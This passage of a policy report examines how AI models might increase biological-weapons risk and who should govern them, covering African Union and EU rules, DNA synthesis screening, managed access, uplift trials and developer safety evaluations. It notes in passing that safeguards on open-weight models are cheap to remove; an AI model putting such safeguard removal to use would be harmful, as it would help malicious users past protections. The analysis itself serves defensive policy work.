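The same division exists within countries. Biosafety often belongs to an environment ministry, biosecurity to the defence or security services, and AI to a ministry for digital affairs. If hackers broke into a laboratory's biological design software, the laboratory might report it to the cybersecurity authority, while the officials who know how the stolen files could be used might hear about it late or not at all. Masisi and colleagues want joint reporting procedures for such cases.

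Better coordination among the African Union's health bodies might help. *The Imperative of a Unified AU Health Architecture* (Sanusi, 2025) describes overlapping mandates among the Africa CDC, the African Medicines Agency, AUDA-NEPAD, the Union's own health department and its animal health bodies. In July 2025 the Africa CDC and the African Union Commission agreed to form a joint coordination team, which includes AUDA-NEPAD, the agency that wrote an AI roadmap. The team could take up biological AI models without waiting for a new committee, although its stated purpose is to coordinate health policy.

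Sanusi goes further and proposes a permanent forum for all these bodies, with a small secretariat. He acknowledges the worry that this would add another layer to a crowded system, but replies that a similar forum has made the Union's work on governance and human rights more coherent.

Tombe and Kilungu put more weight on national institutions. They describe how organised networks of social media accounts used AI-generated images to support the Kenyan government during protests over a tax bill in 2024. The government also shut down the internet. Governments would have to enforce any continental rule on AI, and some have misused the technology themselves.

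### The European Union and other regions

The European Union (EU) shows how much a regional body can do when its members give it the power to make and enforce law. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states, so national parliaments do not have to pass it into their own law. It also binds companies based outside the EU if they offer their models in the EU.

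The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add smaller ones. The company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble mentions the danger that a model could make biological and other weapons easier to develop. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, specifically requires signatories to assess that danger.

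The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its annual global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No African or global body has comparable powers over an AI company.

But the Act is much weaker on biological AI models. Many need far less computing power than the threshold and may be too specialised to count as general-purpose. The Act also exempts models that scientists develop solely for research. A university's protein design tool could therefore be free of the duties that apply to a large chatbot. Masisi and colleagues want regulators to treat AI systems for biological design as high-risk, with an assessment before release, records of biologically relevant outputs and independent oversight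 of sensitive uses.

The European example supports regional action but not leadership by a health agency. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control monitors outbreaks and advises governments, but it has no part in enforcing the EU's rules on AI models. If the African Union followed the same pattern, the Africa CDC would advise on biological risks, and a separate body would regulate the AI companies.

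South-East Asian countries have chosen a looser approach. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in 2025. Companies can use both to assess and manage risks, but no regional regulator checks whether they do. ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, which makes binding rules difficult to agree on. The voluntary guide was ready about a year after ministers asked for it, much sooner than the EU could pass a law. Regional health cooperation has moved more slowly. ASEAN announced a centre for public health emergencies in 2020, and its members later decided to divide the work among Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

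The Pan American Health Organization, which is also the WHO's regional office for the Americas, advises governments. It cannot regulate AI companies either, but since the late 1970s it has bought vaccines jointly for many of its members, which gets small countries better prices than they could negotiate alone. African supporters of regional leadership hope that buying jointly could also give their governments some influence over technology companies.

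### Can a region with few AI companies lead?

The obvious objection is that Africa has few of the companies that a regulator would need to control. Tombe and Kilungu put its share of the world's data centres at 2%. According to Masisi and colleagues, many African research institutions depend on foreign cloud services for computing and data storage, and often order DNA from abroad. Screening of those orders depends largely on the supplier's policy and the law of its home country.

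Supporters reply that Africa bears much of the risk and should not have to wait for others to reduce it. The continent had 180 public health emergencies in 2023, about 90% of them infectious diseases, according to Standley and colleagues. Kebede and James also stress Africa's disproportionate burden in *Global Partnership led Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)*. An engineered pathogen from elsewhere could reach countries whose health services are already dealing with several outbreaks. The continent's average preparedness score rose from 32.4 out of 100 in 2021 to 41.5 in the GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), but it remains low.

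African governments also control access to things that foreign companies and researchers want, and they could start using that control with imports of synthetic DNA. In many parts of the continent, no common rule requires anyone to check that a foreign DNA supplier screens its orders. If Zambia alone required suppliers to prove that they did, a careless supplier might stop selling there. If most African Union members adopted the same rule, the supplier would lose a larger market and have more reason to change. Scientists might face higher prices and longer waits, so governments would need to approve reliable suppliers quickly.

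Governments and universities could also use research permits, refusing to approve or fund a project until the scientists disclosed any AI design tools and explained how they would handle the results. This rule would apply to models from any country, including one that a student had downloaded for free. It would mostly catch careless researchers, since someone planning an attack would be unlikely to apply for a permit.

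Data may be the region's strongest bargaining tool. AI models tend to work less well for populations and places missing from their training data, so developers have a reason to want African data. In November 2025 the Africa CDC called for data systems owned by countries and the region, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Unveils a New Vision for Health Security and Sovereignty*. African negotiators want a federated system for pathogen sequences, under which access to a new collection could depend on security standards, safety tests or a promise not to publish a model trained on it.

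Strict conditions could also backfire by leaving African data out of future models, which would make those models less useful for African patients. African Union members would need compatible data laws, or a developer could go to the country with the weakest rules.

These measures would give African governments more influence over DNA orders, research projects and new data. The measures would have much less effect on general-purpose models, which anyone with a phone can use without a permit or an import licence. The company that runs such a model can change its answers everywhere in a day, and its home government can require it to do so.

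## The case for action by states and companies first

Some people would begin with AI companies, DNA suppliers and their home governments, and bring in international bodies later. They think both kinds of company are well placed to stop someone from misusing AI in biology, because an AI company can prevent its model from helping and a DNA supplier can refuse an order. Both are subject to national law. A company can change its rules in days and a parliament can pass a law in a year or two, while states spent more than three years writing the Pandemic Agreement and still cannot sign it. On this view, the UN and the WHO should wait to see which national rules work and then help other countries adopt them.

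Rules against money laundering spread roughly this way. In 1989 the G7, a group of rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force with a few other countries to write standards for banks. More than 200 countries and territories have since promised to follow those standards, although most had no part in writing the first version.

### Safeguards on general-purpose models

Large AI companies usually have specialists question a powerful general-purpose model about dangerous biological work before releasing it, to see how much it would help a malicious user. If the results worry a company, it can train the model to refuse, add a second program that blocks dangerous answers, or restrict who may use the model. Government scientists at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also test models, mostly by agreement with the companies.

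Safeguards can hinder good research. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. But Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the company does not offer protein design, or some other biological research functions, to general users of its most capable model. A scientist working on a new medicine may have to ask for special access or use a weaker model.

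Outsiders can't easily judge whether a company has drawn the line in the right place. Homeland Security Newswire's news roundup *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* includes the biosecurity group SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio saw the unredacted text and called its external review the first of its kind. Other companies' claims about biological risk have probably had less outside checking.

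A company loses most of its control over an open-weight model when it publishes it, because anyone can then download, run and modify it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the American research institute's work on AI and biology, describes her team's tests of several such models. The team found them roughly as capable as the leading models, with safeguards that were easy and cheap to remove. Guerra also says that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack, so the ease of removing safeguards does not make an attack easy, but it does make other controls more important.

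### Managed access to biological models

A chatbot's user often reveals a purpose in the conversation, but someone using a protein design tool may enter only a sequence, which gives the developer much less evidence of their purpose. Under managed access, the developer confirms who users are and where they work, and opens the most sensitive tools or data only to those with a legitimate need. Research institutions already control access to human genome data similarly to protect privacy.

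Such checks need not apply to every tool. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the ratings from the earlier review of 57 leading tools. RAND and a British think tank placed 13 in the category of high concern and 15 in a group that needed case-by-case assessment. Developers could presumably keep the other 29, about half, open. But many tools are already public, so managed access can protect only future versions and new datasets.

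Developers would also have to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. A researcher at a famous university can prove her position in minutes, while someone at a new laboratory in Lusaka may belong to an institution the developer has never heard of. RAND is building an observatory to rate tools as they appear, and plans to reserve detailed assessments for "trusted government audiences". Somebody will have to decide which governments qualify, and that decision could easily become political.

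### Synthesis screening

The United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

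When a university with a federal grant orders a gene, the supplier will have to verify the customer and check the sequence with software that NIST has tested. The company that runs the software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier will report any concern it cannot resolve. The supplier must keep its records for at least eight years. NIST will send test orders to see whether suppliers and their software catch them. A university that breaks the rules could lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

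The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. Screening DNA ordered by mail misses DNA made on these machines, so each machine will have to block any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money can still buy DNA from any supplier. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening and may be able to undercut competitors that do. NTI reports that major American DNA makers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market. One of two bills before Congress would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Until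 Congress acts, a later president can revise the policy, and NIST will carry out its share of the work only if it has the money.

AI has also made screening technically harder. Older software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but a biological AI model might design a harmful sequence that doesn't. American officials had therefore planned for suppliers to start judging sequences by what they do on 13 October 2026. Shortly before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance. The new policy makes NIST responsible for the list of worrying sequences and the method for identifying them.

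### What the law requires, and which standards cross borders

National law covers these measures very unevenly, even in countries with large AI or biotechnology industries.

| Measure | Who runs it | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and safeguards for general-purpose models | AI companies, with some government testers | No general federal duty; California makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks | Security assessments for many public services, mainly concerned with unlawful content | Mostly voluntary |
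| Managed access to biological models | Companies, universities and holders of data | Mostly voluntary | Mostly voluntary | Mostly voluntary |
| Synthesis screening | DNA makers and screening companies | Compulsory for purchases by federally funded researchers, fully from October 2027 | Buyers must register listed equipment and agents; the 2021 Biosecurity Law sets no detailed screening method | Government guidance since 2024 |

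The European Union has binding rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission proposed compulsory DNA screening in December 2025.

Synthesis screening has the most developed international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published a standard for makers of synthetic genes in 2024 that includes biosecurity screening. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009 whose members include American and Chinese companies, has its own screening protocol. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, offers free screening software, which lowers the cost for small suppliers.

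Access to the American market could spread screening further. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements to keep their customers, without any treaty. The new policy covers anyone who receives a share of a federal grant. If that includes foreign partners, a Ugandan university working on an American project, for example, would have to use a certified supplier, and a European DNA maker that wanted its business would need certification. Hopkins also wants American rules to match ISO standards, which would save suppliers from satisfying several sets of requirements.

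### RAND's nine safeguards

The most detailed plan for combining these measures is *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a study that RAND (2026) released in August. The study covers only events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, as Guerra explains in RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count, so the threshold would be roughly 70 million deaths. The results may not apply to smaller attacks, which are probably easier to carry out and harder to prevent.

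Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* outlines the method. The authors divided the path from the first idea to a finished weapon into steps and assessed what different kinds of actor could do at each one. They then examined how much each safeguard would slow an actor down at the main milestones. They settled on nine measures:

- Three limit who can obtain hazardous information or use risky AI tools, for example through managed access and through safeguards on open-source models.
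- One expands the screening of biological materials and the people who buy them.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, a fast response to outbreaks, and attribution, which means working out who was responsible.

The value of each measure depends on the attacker. Someone working alone with little money or training may give up if a chatbot refuses to help and a supplier turns down the order. A government with its own scientists and laboratories doesn't need either. RAND thinks such a government is more likely to hold back if it expects investigators to identify it or a quick response to limit what an attack could achieve.

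This finding only partly supports the case for states and companies acting first. Controlling model access and DNA orders is a good way to stop amateurs, but early warning and outbreak response depend on health agencies. Other countries also may not believe an accusation that comes only from a rival government. RAND also found that several of the measures become less effective if the United States acts alone.

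No attack of this kind has happened, so RAND's assessment relies heavily on expert judgement. Other specialists have reached similar conclusions. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also favours better disease surveillance, attribution and checks before DNA synthesis, and adds rewards for people who find weaknesses in an AI system's safeguards.

### Who could pool the warning signs?

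RAND argues for sharing information because a careful attacker would divide the work among several companies. One AI company might see a few odd questions, another might see a few more, and two DNA suppliers in different countries might each receive a slightly unusual order. A student's project could explain any one of these. Somebody who saw all four might decide to investigate, but nobody is currently able to see them all.

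The American screening policy will bring some of this information together, since federal authorities will receive flagged DNA orders. It will not bring in chatbot conversations or orders that foreign suppliers receive from customers outside the policy. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, but the Forum has no police powers and does not represent DNA makers.

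Sharing records also creates risks. Questions to a chatbot can reveal trade secrets or a user's illness, and some governments would want to see their critics' questions. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) studied a related idea, a tamper-evident record of how someone designed a sequence. They found the technology mature. The bigger obstacles were that no organisation exists to run the shared system, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions have staff to review the records. They recommend settling the governance before spending more on the technology.

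No existing international body is an obvious choice. The BWC's Implementation Support Unit is too small and has no authority to handle intelligence. Governments report outbreaks to the WHO in confidence, and they might become less open if it also collected information about criminal suspects. The Resolution 1540 committee deals with the right threat but mainly reviews national laws.

Interpol, the international police organisation, is probably the best fit among them for cases involving individuals or terrorist groups. It has 196 member countries, secure channels between their police forces and a programme on bioterrorism. But its constitution forbids it to take part in political or military matters, so it would be poorly suited to dealing with a suspected state weapons programme.

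The money-laundering rules could be a model for a less centralised arrangement. Banks report suspicious payments to a national office, and more than 170 of these offices exchange information through the Egmont Group. AI companies and DNA makers could report to similar offices, which would ask one another about particular people or orders without putting every record in one database. Interpol could help in urgent cases, and the WHO would hear only about cases that endangered health. Countries without such an office would need help to set one up, because otherwise people trying to avoid being reported would order from companies there.

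### Washington, Beijing and the expert meetings

The United States is unlikely to accept a UN body with authority over this system if that authority extends to AI companies. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. A year later, the United States again spoke in the Council against global regulation of AI.

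The US position leaves more room for agreement than its language suggests. In the 2025 debate, Secretary-General Guterres said that AI "must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons", according to the UN transcript. That same week, President Trump had promised an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. The dispute is mostly about who should supervise AI companies. Governments could start with a common standard for DNA orders, which would not require the United States to give a UN body any say over its AI industry.

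Supporters of this approach also put some hope in direct talks between the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November. The two countries reached a narrow agreement in November 2024, when their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A similar statement could commit both governments to have their companies test whether models give dangerous biological help, although neither government could check the other's results.

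Expert meetings help prepare such agreements because scientists can discuss an idea before their governments have to take a position on it. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting in April at Asilomar in California, where more than 100 experts discussed how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a smaller workshop held alongside the 2025 Paris AI summit, where about 25 experts from governments, companies and research institutions discussed what level of risk should lead to action and what research was most urgent.

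The AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together experts and policymakers in AI and the life sciences, is more permanent and includes a wider range of countries. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, written in association with the forum, warns that AI could make biological attacks easier and the worst ones more damaging. Its 43 signatories, who signed as individuals, include people from Anthropic, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, Tsinghua University and Nigeria's biotechnology agency. The statement calls on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop safeguards together. It does not mention the UN or the WHO, or specify who should take charge.

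### Countries and suppliers outside the system

The states-and-companies approach would leave most countries following rules they did not write. The Ugandan university in the earlier example could lose its grant by buying from the wrong supplier, but Uganda has no vote on how NIST certifies suppliers. A rule written in Washington may make African laboratories' orders from foreign DNA makers safer but also delay them without anyone in Washington noticing.

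A second problem is that careless suppliers could set up, or stay, in countries without rules. The usual answer is that this matters little because a few producers supply most of the market. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has long said that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. If that is right, a dozen or so governments could regulate most of the industry without waiting for all 193 UN member states.

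But the figure is the industry's own estimate, and it measures capacity rather than the number of suppliers. If ten large companies made 80% of the world's synthetic genes and ninety small ones made the rest, rules for the large companies would cover most honest customers but leave a malicious one with ninety other suppliers to try. The estimate also gives little information about benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order.

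*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post for the charitable funder Sentinel Bio, uses a stricter measure. Its goal is for more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Its other target is for 90% of providers to catch worrying sequences in realistic tests. The targets suggest that Monrad, Janika and Tessa think the industry has some way to go.

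Better public data may be hard to get, partly because publishing it could help malicious buyers. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave such buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through, and a detailed public list of non-screening companies would remove that uncertainty. Governments could still share such a list among themselves, and customs officers in a country with few scientists could use it to decide which parcels to check.

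The few-producers argument is weaker for AI models. A small number of companies run the most popular chatbots, but RAND's tests suggest that someone refused by one of them can download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards. Several leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers, whom American rules alone would not reach. The argument barely applies to biological models, because they come from many developers in many countries.

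A few governments can therefore probably achieve the most by acting first on DNA screening, and other countries could benefit at little cost. A Zambian regulator could accept suppliers that NIST has certified instead of testing them itself. But Zambia would then depend on an American list that a later president could change, and that NIST could stop updating if its funding ran out.

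## How much AI adds to the biological threat

The more urgently Zambia needs protection, the stronger the case for accepting that dependence. If AI adds little to the biological threat, or does so slowly, governments can wait for the BWC talks and the Pandemic Agreement. If AI will soon add a lot, a verification system that may not arrive until 2032 looks much too late, and rules for DNA synthesis companies and AI companies become more attractive, even to countries that had no part in writing them.

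Researchers have tried to measure directly how much AI helps people with biological tasks, and their results depend heavily on whether people work at a computer or at a laboratory bench.

### A trial with beginners in a real laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted, without instruction, five tasks that together model the skills needed to produce a virus.

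AI did not help more people complete the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the core task that most people completed, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through the other tasks before they stopped.

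Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in an additional analysis after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 beginners would succeed without AI, the central estimate means about 14 would succeed with it, but the true number could plausibly be from 7 to 26. They estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all.

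The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it. Actual success rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also cannot show what newer models would do. The most recent model it included came out in August 2025, and AI companies have released several generations since. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine.

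In other ways the trial was easier than real life. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find without attracting attention, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies with an interest in the result, helped fund the trial. The Forum had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the people who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

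It is unclear why AI made so little difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners needed to see the work demonstrated. But SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could change the result considerably if bad advice was the main obstacle, but may not change it much if the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill.

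### Results from work on computers

AI has helped beginners much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This figure and the 1.4 from the laboratory trial measure different things, and Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such estimates directly. Earlier studies by OpenAI and RAND, which used older models, found little or no benefit even for written plans.

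AI models can also do better than experts on written questions. In one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly within their own specialities. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write such questions in the right technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

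People with some university training in biology may therefore gain more from AI than complete beginners do. The trial left out anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so its results are only partly reassuring.

The gap between computer work and laboratory work may also narrow as laboratories automate. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot followed instructions written by an AI model. Scientists have also used biological AI models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs proved viable. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

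Chan and colleagues cite one analysis that considers the barrier of hands-on skill overstated and argues that current models can guide a user accurately through difficult work. Beginners may still fail to follow accurate guidance, so a new trial would have to measure how often they succeed.

### What developers found in their own tests

AI companies have tested newer models than those in the trial, and some have reached more worrying conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapon threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use an existing type of weapon. It reaches the novel-weapon threshold if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

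Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the known-weapon threshold but not the novel-weapon threshold. It calls the first judgement conservative, because it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached a threshold. Biology experts who tried to misuse the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

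Anthropic's verdict on known weapons does not necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, although many of the trial's participants were science students with roughly the background Anthropic has in mind. The models Anthropic assessed are about a year newer than those in the trial, and the company is deciding when to take precautions, which does not require proof that beginners would succeed. Its testers also noticed that Mythos 5.1 made mistakes that knowledgeable users tended to catch and others carried forward, which is consistent with the trial.

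The verdict on novel weapons may not last long. Anthropic had already called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in *Claude Fable 5*, the card for an earlier pair of 2026 models. For the September card, teams of biologists worked with AI specialists on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of teams with a relevant specialist from that of teams without one, and seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. But the model rarely came up with new ideas, and its plans were often too optimistic until somebody challenged them.

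Cheaper models are also gaining abilities that once required the largest ones. On its transparency page in October, Anthropic (2026) applied the known-weapon threshold to Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model for high-volume work. If the same happens at other developers, governments may soon have to deal with many more models at this level.

Less evidence is available for other companies. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests that OpenAI reported in November. The model had to predict which hypotheses unpublished experiments would support, invent new methods in computational biology, and run part of a simulated laboratory. These tests are more relevant to what a skilled scientist could do with AI than to what a beginner could, and none involved work in a physical laboratory.

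Companies also choose their own tests, so outsiders cannot directly compare the results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These questions are easy to repeat and compare, but the laboratory trial suggests that high scores on them can overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

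### Who checked the results?

Outsiders took part in much of Anthropic's testing, and Sequitur Research, an outside organisation, designed OpenAI's simulated laboratory test. Helping with tests is different from independently examining all the evidence and deciding whether the company reached the right verdict. SecureBio's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report came close to such an independent assessment.

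Nobody appears to have done the same for the September card. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of the novel-weapon threshold, but it is based only on public evidence. The review objects that the verdict may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, including just three on chemical weapons. It also raises the concern that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risks, although the company gave outsiders a version of the model to check for other dangers.

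Government scientists could fill this gap. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Up to two-thirds of this money could therefore come from companies whose models the lab may need to criticise. Foreign governments would probably want to know how the lab protects its independence before relying on its findings.

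### The International AI Safety Report and the Paris workshop

Governments that distrust companies' own results can turn to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and other experts reviewed existing research for the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. The report's international backers nominated an advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*).

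In an analysis that shares the title of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi (2026) reports that the report's experts found potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools. This is the same share as RAND's 13 high-concern tools out of 57. The two figures probably come from the same review and should not count as separate evidence. They describe what the tools could do, not how likely anyone is to succeed with them.

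*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a "fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research since the first edition. Its strength is limited by the studies available at the time, and it came out about two weeks before the results of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues cite it for the point that few people had studied whether good test scores lead to better laboratory work.

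The summary of the Paris workshop that RAND held with NTI contains no estimate of how much AI adds to the threat. The workshop relied on expert opinion, which the organisers gathered through advance questionnaires and three discussions, and a different group of experts might have had other priorities.

Its most useful result is a way to act before everyone agrees on the size of the threat. Participants strongly supported "if-then" rules, which link a measurable warning sign to a response that governments or companies have agreed on in advance. For example, governments might agree that if an independent trial found that a new model doubled beginners' success in the laboratory, its developer would have to check the identity of anyone using it for advanced biology. People who think the risk is small could accept such a rule because it might never take effect.

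Anthropic's thresholds already work much like this, except that the company chooses the warning sign, decides whether the model has reached it and selects the response. Participants in Paris wanted several institutions to measure the risk together, and suggested looking for contacts in organisations such as the WHO and UN institutes. A WHO or UN office could help agree on the tests, but a company or national laboratory would probably have to run them, since neither the WHO nor the UN has a laboratory for testing AI models.

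### Individuals, groups and governments

An average figure for uplift hides large differences between the people who might misuse AI. Chan and colleagues want future studies to report results separately for each kind of user, because the same model can help different users in different ways. Different institutions would also have to deal with the different kinds of user.

| Actor | What AI mainly adds | Whose work matters most |
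|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Information and help when something goes wrong | AI companies, DNA makers and national police |
| Organised group | The same help, shared among people with different skills and equipment | The same bodies, with Interpol and the Resolution 1540 committee |
| Laboratory insider | Help for someone who already has access and may get past normal checks | Laboratories, using WHO guidance or Africa CDC training |
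| Government | Faster work by its own specialists | The BWC, the Secretary-General's Mechanism and the Security Council |

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, so AI itself does not yet belong in the table.

The laboratory trial is most relevant to lone individuals, and its result is fairly reassuring about them. But the danger also depends on how many people try, which a trial with paid volunteers cannot measure. Suppose that, without AI, ten people would make a serious attempt over a decade, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.014. If AI also triples the number of people who try, it rises to 0.042, about four times the original figure.

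Groups with scientific training are more worrying because their members can ask better questions and catch the model's mistakes. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily. The word "could" leaves open whether any of the scientists meant harm. Still, the cases show that an AI company may be the first to notice suspicious work by people who already have laboratory skills, and that police or a health agency may hear of it only if the company decides to tell them.

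The relative gain from AI is probably smaller for governments, which can already hire experts. Chan and colleagues warn that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and automated equipment. Neither the trial nor Anthropic's thresholds measure this effect. A government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company would see its questions. Preventing a state programme therefore still depends mainly on the BWC and on other governments' ability to detect a breach.

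## Whether existing law reaches AI models and their developers

The BWC, Resolution 1540 and the International Health Regulations do not mention AI, but they may still apply to it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers interpret a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its words, in context and in light of its purpose. A broad phrase in the 1972 BWC can therefore cover technology invented fifty years later.

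If governments already have a legal duty to control AI models, they need to carry it out and may not need a new treaty. More money for the BWC or the WHO will not create that duty if it does not exist.

### The purpose test in Article I

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden germs. *The Biological Weapons Convention at Fifty* (de Vries, Burck and Veini, 2025) calls this the general purpose criterion. A hospital laboratory may keep a small sample of a dangerous bacterium to check its diagnostic tests, but a government that grew far more of it than any peaceful project could use would break the treaty.

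The ban in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus designed with AI is treated the same as a natural one. In 2011 the parties agreed that Article I applies to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant sciences, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026).

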